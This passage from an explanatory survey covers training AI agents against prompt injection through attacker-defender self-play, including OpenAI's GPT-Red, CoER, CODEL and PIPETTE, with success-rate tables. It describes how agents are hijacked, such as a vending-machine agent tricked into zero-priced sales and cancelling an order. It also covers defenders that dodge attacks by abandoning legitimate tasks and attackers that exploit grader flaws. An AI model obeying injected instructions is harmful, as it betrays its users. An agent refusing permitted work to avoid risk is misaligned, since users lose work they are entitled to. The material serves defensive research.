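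They also tested attackers saved at different points in a self-play run against defenders from throughout the run. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against almost every defender, so there was no sign of the cycling in which alternating training can get stuck. But all these attackers came from the same run, so the test could not reveal kinds of attack that never appeared during the run.

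### GPT-Red against people and working systems

OpenAI tested GPT-Red in a replica of a 2025 public contest in which people tried to inject instructions into agents. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), the attacker found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

Training accounts for only part of that lead. GPT-5.5, which had not been trained as an attacker, roughly matched the people when it had to submit an attack without trying it first, and did much better when it could test its drafts on the target. Wallace and colleagues point out that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red never produces.

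On ten data-theft tasks against a programming agent, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 did about equally well at first. GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder tasks, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It developed its attacks against a simulation, then used them on the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 to sell at that same price, and cancelling another customer's order. Keeping the real agent's weights secret did not protect it, because attacks developed on a close copy also worked on the real agent.

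### How robust GPT-5.6 became

After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used it to generate injections for training its next models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes three of these models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and most economical. Because GPT-Red's training was already over, the GPT-5.6 models were not among the defenders in its self-play.

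Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, it fails a sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. OpenAI had been training its products against weaker versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. The comparison is therefore between two stages of this training, and the difference may also reflect other improvements in the newer model.

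The results differ a great deal between tests:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | An attacker that specialised in them | 4.1% of attacks |
| Indirect injections in the contest scenarios | GPT-Red, with trials on the target | Below 4% of attempts |
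| Attacks, data sets and a type of task held out of training | GPT-Red | 11% to under 50% |
| Indirect injections from the 2025 contest | People | 0% of attacks |

The 0.05% success rate does not hold even for all direct injections. Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning succeed about 4% of the time, roughly 80 times as often, though they had succeeded 94.8% of the time against GPT-5.1.

The fourth row reports the hardest test. For one part of it, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one data set from each general area, such as web search, and all tasks in which an agent writes software with broad access to tools. Some of what GPT-5.6 learned carried over to stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks, but many attacks still worked. Some of the apparent failures come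 from ambiguous tasks and grading errors.

The 0% in the last row overstates GPT-5.6's robustness. People wrote those injections for the contest, against earlier models, and nobody revised them after seeing GPT-5.6's responses. GPT-Red did adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios, but the same GPT-Red had supplied the training data. None of these tests used a new attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6, and the last Go defender lost to new opponents even though it beat every opponent it had trained against.

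Indirect injections remain much more successful than direct ones. After an update to OpenAI's figures in August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gave average success rates for indirect injections of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol, the most capable of the three, was slightly the easiest to hijack. These rates are per attempt in OpenAI's test environments, not a customer's chance of a breach. The other safeguards around a product, which the rates leave out, lower that risk, but attackers can raise it by trying repeatedly. At 3.77% per attempt, twenty independent attempts would give a 54% chance of at least one success, compared with 1% at the rate for direct injections. Real attempts are correlated, which probably lowers both figures.

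OpenAI trained GPT-Red less on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, and plans to extend its training in all three areas. Results for short text injections may not carry over to them.

### What co-training contributes

OpenAI's results combine the effects of self-play, large scale and many kinds of task. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, separates some of the steps. Attacker and defender both started from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights. A task could contain several places for an injection, and the attacker saw the defender's response to each injection before writing the next.

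They first taught the attacker from 3,995 successful attacks by two other models. They then trained both sides together with reinforcement learning, using these rewards for the defender:

- +1 for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's
- −0.2 for resisting the attack but failing the user's task
- −1 for carrying out the attacker's task, whether or not it also completed the user's

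The attacker scored 1 for a successful attack and 0.05 for a failed one written entirely in the required format. To keep both sides from adapting only to the latest opponent, Zhang and colleagues saved earlier versions of each and mixed them into training. The newest attacker faced the newest defender in 40% of attacked tasks. The newest defender faced past attackers in another 25%, and the newest attacker faced past defenders in 25%. The remaining 10% used fixed attacks.

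In the third stage, attackers saved from the co-training tried to hijack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Whenever programs verified that one of these models had completed the user's task and acted safely, the researchers kept a record of its actions as a demonstration. They then trained the defender to imitate 5,760 records, including 853 from tasks where no attack had been triggered.

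These are the results against an attacker that adapts during each task, averaged over three evaluations of 1,187 cases. Safe completion means that the agent finished the user's task and did not carry out the attacker's:

| Training of the defender | Attack success rate, share of cases | Safe completion | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% | 77.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% | 75.6% |
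| Co-training, newest opponents only | 28.1% | 52.9% | 80.0% |
| Co-training, with past opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% | 79.2% |
| Co-training, then demonstrations | 0.2% | 76.2% | 80.5% |

Reinforcement learning on fixed attacks had already lowered the attack success rate by 10 points. Co-training with past opponents lowered it by another 5 points, but the agent was still hijacked in a quarter of cases. Nearly all the remaining improvement came with the demonstrations.

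It would be easy to conclude that the learned attacker hardly matters, but a further experiment shows otherwise. Zhang and colleagues varied the model they started from and the attacks used while collecting demonstrations, and kept the teachers and the amount of data the same. These are the resulting attack success rates:

| Starting model | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under learned attackers |
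|---|---|---|
| Without co-training | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| After co-training | 9.0% | 0.25% |

Training on demonstrations under fixed attacks reached 15.0% without any co-training, a better result than co-training alone. This is probably because a demonstration shows the defender what to do at each step, while a reward at the end of a long task indicates only that it failed. Co-training still helped, because the learned attackers produced more useful demonstrations and the defender had a better starting point.

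The teacher models were already robust. The same attacker hijacked GLM-5.2, which supplied four-fifths of the demonstrations, in only 0.42% of cases. The last stage therefore works partly by transferring robustness from a stronger model, which the developer of the strongest model cannot do.

Zhang and colleagues also trained an attacker further against the frozen final defender, and its success rate peaked at 0.59%. This is closer to a test with a fresh attacker than anything OpenAI reports, but the attacker began from a version saved during the co-training and shared the defender's original weights. In Go, a different starting point was enough to produce an entirely new attack. Letting four saved attackers try each case twice raised the share of cases with at least one success from 0.25% after one attempt to 4.97% after eight.

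Attacks from outside the training give a less favourable picture:

| External test | No training | Co-training | Co-training, then demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 13.3% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| AgentDyn | 31.8% | 17.1% | 2.5% |
| InjecAgent, strengthened attacks | 22.7% | 17.4% | 2.0% |
| AgentLAB | 37.4% | 15.8% | 14.1% |

The final defender does well in the first three tests, which use attacks written in advance. In AgentLAB, the attacker was GPT-5.4, which comes from another model family and adapted its attacks. The demonstrations lowered its success rate by less than two points, although they had almost eliminated successful attacks by the study's own attacker. The study trained only one final defender, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

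An attacker can adapt without being trained. In *CODEL*, a search program arranges possible attacks in a tree, with branches for when to inject, which method to use and how to word the instructions. It concentrates on branches whose attacks have worked on the current defender, especially those that took longest to work. The defender then trains on the results, and the search resumes. This reduced the attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2%.

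### Why the larger collection gave the weaker defence

A learned attacker can produce thousands of injections, but that does not mean it has found thousands of weaknesses. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, describes a study of this problem by a team from three universities: Waterloo in Canada, Zhejiang in China and KTH in Sweden. They compared two attack tools. One was RL-Hammer. The other was the tool that Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) introduced in *PISmith*, which uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker that can only query its target. Both tools attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks, and the researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tested it with three new attacks:

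| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after retraining, worst of three attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

PISmith had found more attacks on more tasks, but the model trained on them was easier to hijack. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition, since a tool that finds a working technique tends to reuse it across tasks. Both tools have checks meant to encourage variety, but the checks compare wording, and RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. By the researchers' measure, both collections gained little variety after the early part of training.

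With only forty tasks, two equally good defences would differ by at least eight hijacked tasks about one time in ten, by Fisher's exact test. The researchers also picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked against the undefended model, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried, which makes chance a less likely explanation but does not prove that lack of variety was the cause.

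He and colleagues had found a related problem when they added RL-Hammer's attacks to a training set of fixed ones. The added attacks clustered around two templates. After training, the average success rate of fixed attacks not seen in training fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but for one family it rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. An adaptive search still hijacked the model in 40% of cases.

Their remedy measures variety by technique instead of wording. A language model describes the technique behind each attack, and a program turns the description into a list of numbers, x. The program then tries to rebuild x from a small dictionary of known techniques, V, by choosing weights z that minimise:

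½ ‖x − Vz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the part of the attack that the known techniques fail to reproduce. The second penalises using many techniques at once, so only the few most relevant ones get much weight. Another language model then rates how well those few explain the attack. A poor rating means the technique is probably new, so the attacker earns a larger reward. Two attacks that differ only in wording get nearly the same description, so rewording an old attack earns little.

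In a trial with this reward, attacks became less like known ones, and an unfamiliar attack's success rate against defenders trained on them fell from 50% to 20%. In a run without the reward, attacks became more like known ones, and the unfamiliar attack's success rate rose from 20% to 25%. However, the run with the reward started with a much higher success rate, and the two runs ended only five points apart.

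The full method also trains the defender to reason, before each action, about whether the action serves the user's request. The request is a stable thing to check against because an attacker can't change it by rewording an injection. Six adaptive attacks succeeded on average 2.92% of the time against one model and 3.75% against another, and none exceeded 10%.

The Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH researchers who compared the two tools built a similar system, PIPETTE. Off-the-shelf injections succeeded against it less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who kept revising their injections over around 250 tries hijacked up to 4 of the 40 difficult tasks.

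### Refusals, abandoned tasks and other shortcuts

A model can resist every prompt injection by refusing to do anything. Refusal is often the right response to a jailbreak, but an agent's user has usually asked for something legitimate. If the agent stops whenever a document looks suspicious, anyone who can add text to a document it reads can block the user's task.

How much a defender gains by giving up depends on its reward. In CoER, abandoning a task always scores −0.2. If the defender continues, with probability p of finishing safely and probability q of being hijacked, its expected score is:

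1.2p − 0.8q − 0.2

Continuing is better as long as 1.2p exceeds 0.8q, so the defender should give up only when a hijack is more than 1.5 times as likely as a safe finish. CODEL scores each step separately. Rejecting an injection earns 2 points and wasting the step costs 2.5, so a defender that rejects the attack and then stops working loses half a point, while one that also makes progress earns 3.2.

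Such rewards for usefulness seem to work. CoER's defender completed slightly more unattacked tasks than the original model, and Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% after PIPETTE training, up from 61.86%. Without them, the defender can become much less useful. In He and colleagues' experiment with RL-Hammer's attacks, the defender learned by imitating safe answers, and its completion rate on unattacked tasks fell from 61.9% to 49.5%. Training it to reason about the user's request brought this back to 54.6%.

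OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities were unaffected and that its robustness did not come from refusing legitimate requests. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports that the newer model still improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, handling unsafe requests more safely and refusing fewer harmless ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The same caution applies to tests of prompt injection.

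A model can still do better on one of the two aims than on the other. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

Attackers can also learn shortcuts. Some of OpenAI's attackers learned to use unusual characters or formats that could make an automatic grader count a harmless answer as a broken rule. A defender trained on such attacks learns to satisfy the grader, which helps little against a real attacker. In the jailbreak environments, the attacker could have supplied the forbidden content itself and asked only for a translation. OpenAI rejects these attacks because the answer would give the user no new information. It also rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

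### Current models under longer attacks

The most recent tests show how much measured robustness depends on the attacker's effort. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) tested leading models against each other as attackers and defenders. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust defender. When it defended against itself with its reasoning hidden, it resisted 87% of attacks limited to 150 queries, but only 66% of attacks with the full query budget. No model resisted every attack, and attacks worked better when the attacker could see the defender's reasoning.

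Measured robustness also depends on the attack program. An existing program broke only 2 of 80 scenarios, and giving it more turns did not seem to help. The study's own attacker broke 6 within 25 queries. A developer who used only the existing program would have recorded 97.5% robustness and had no reason to test further.
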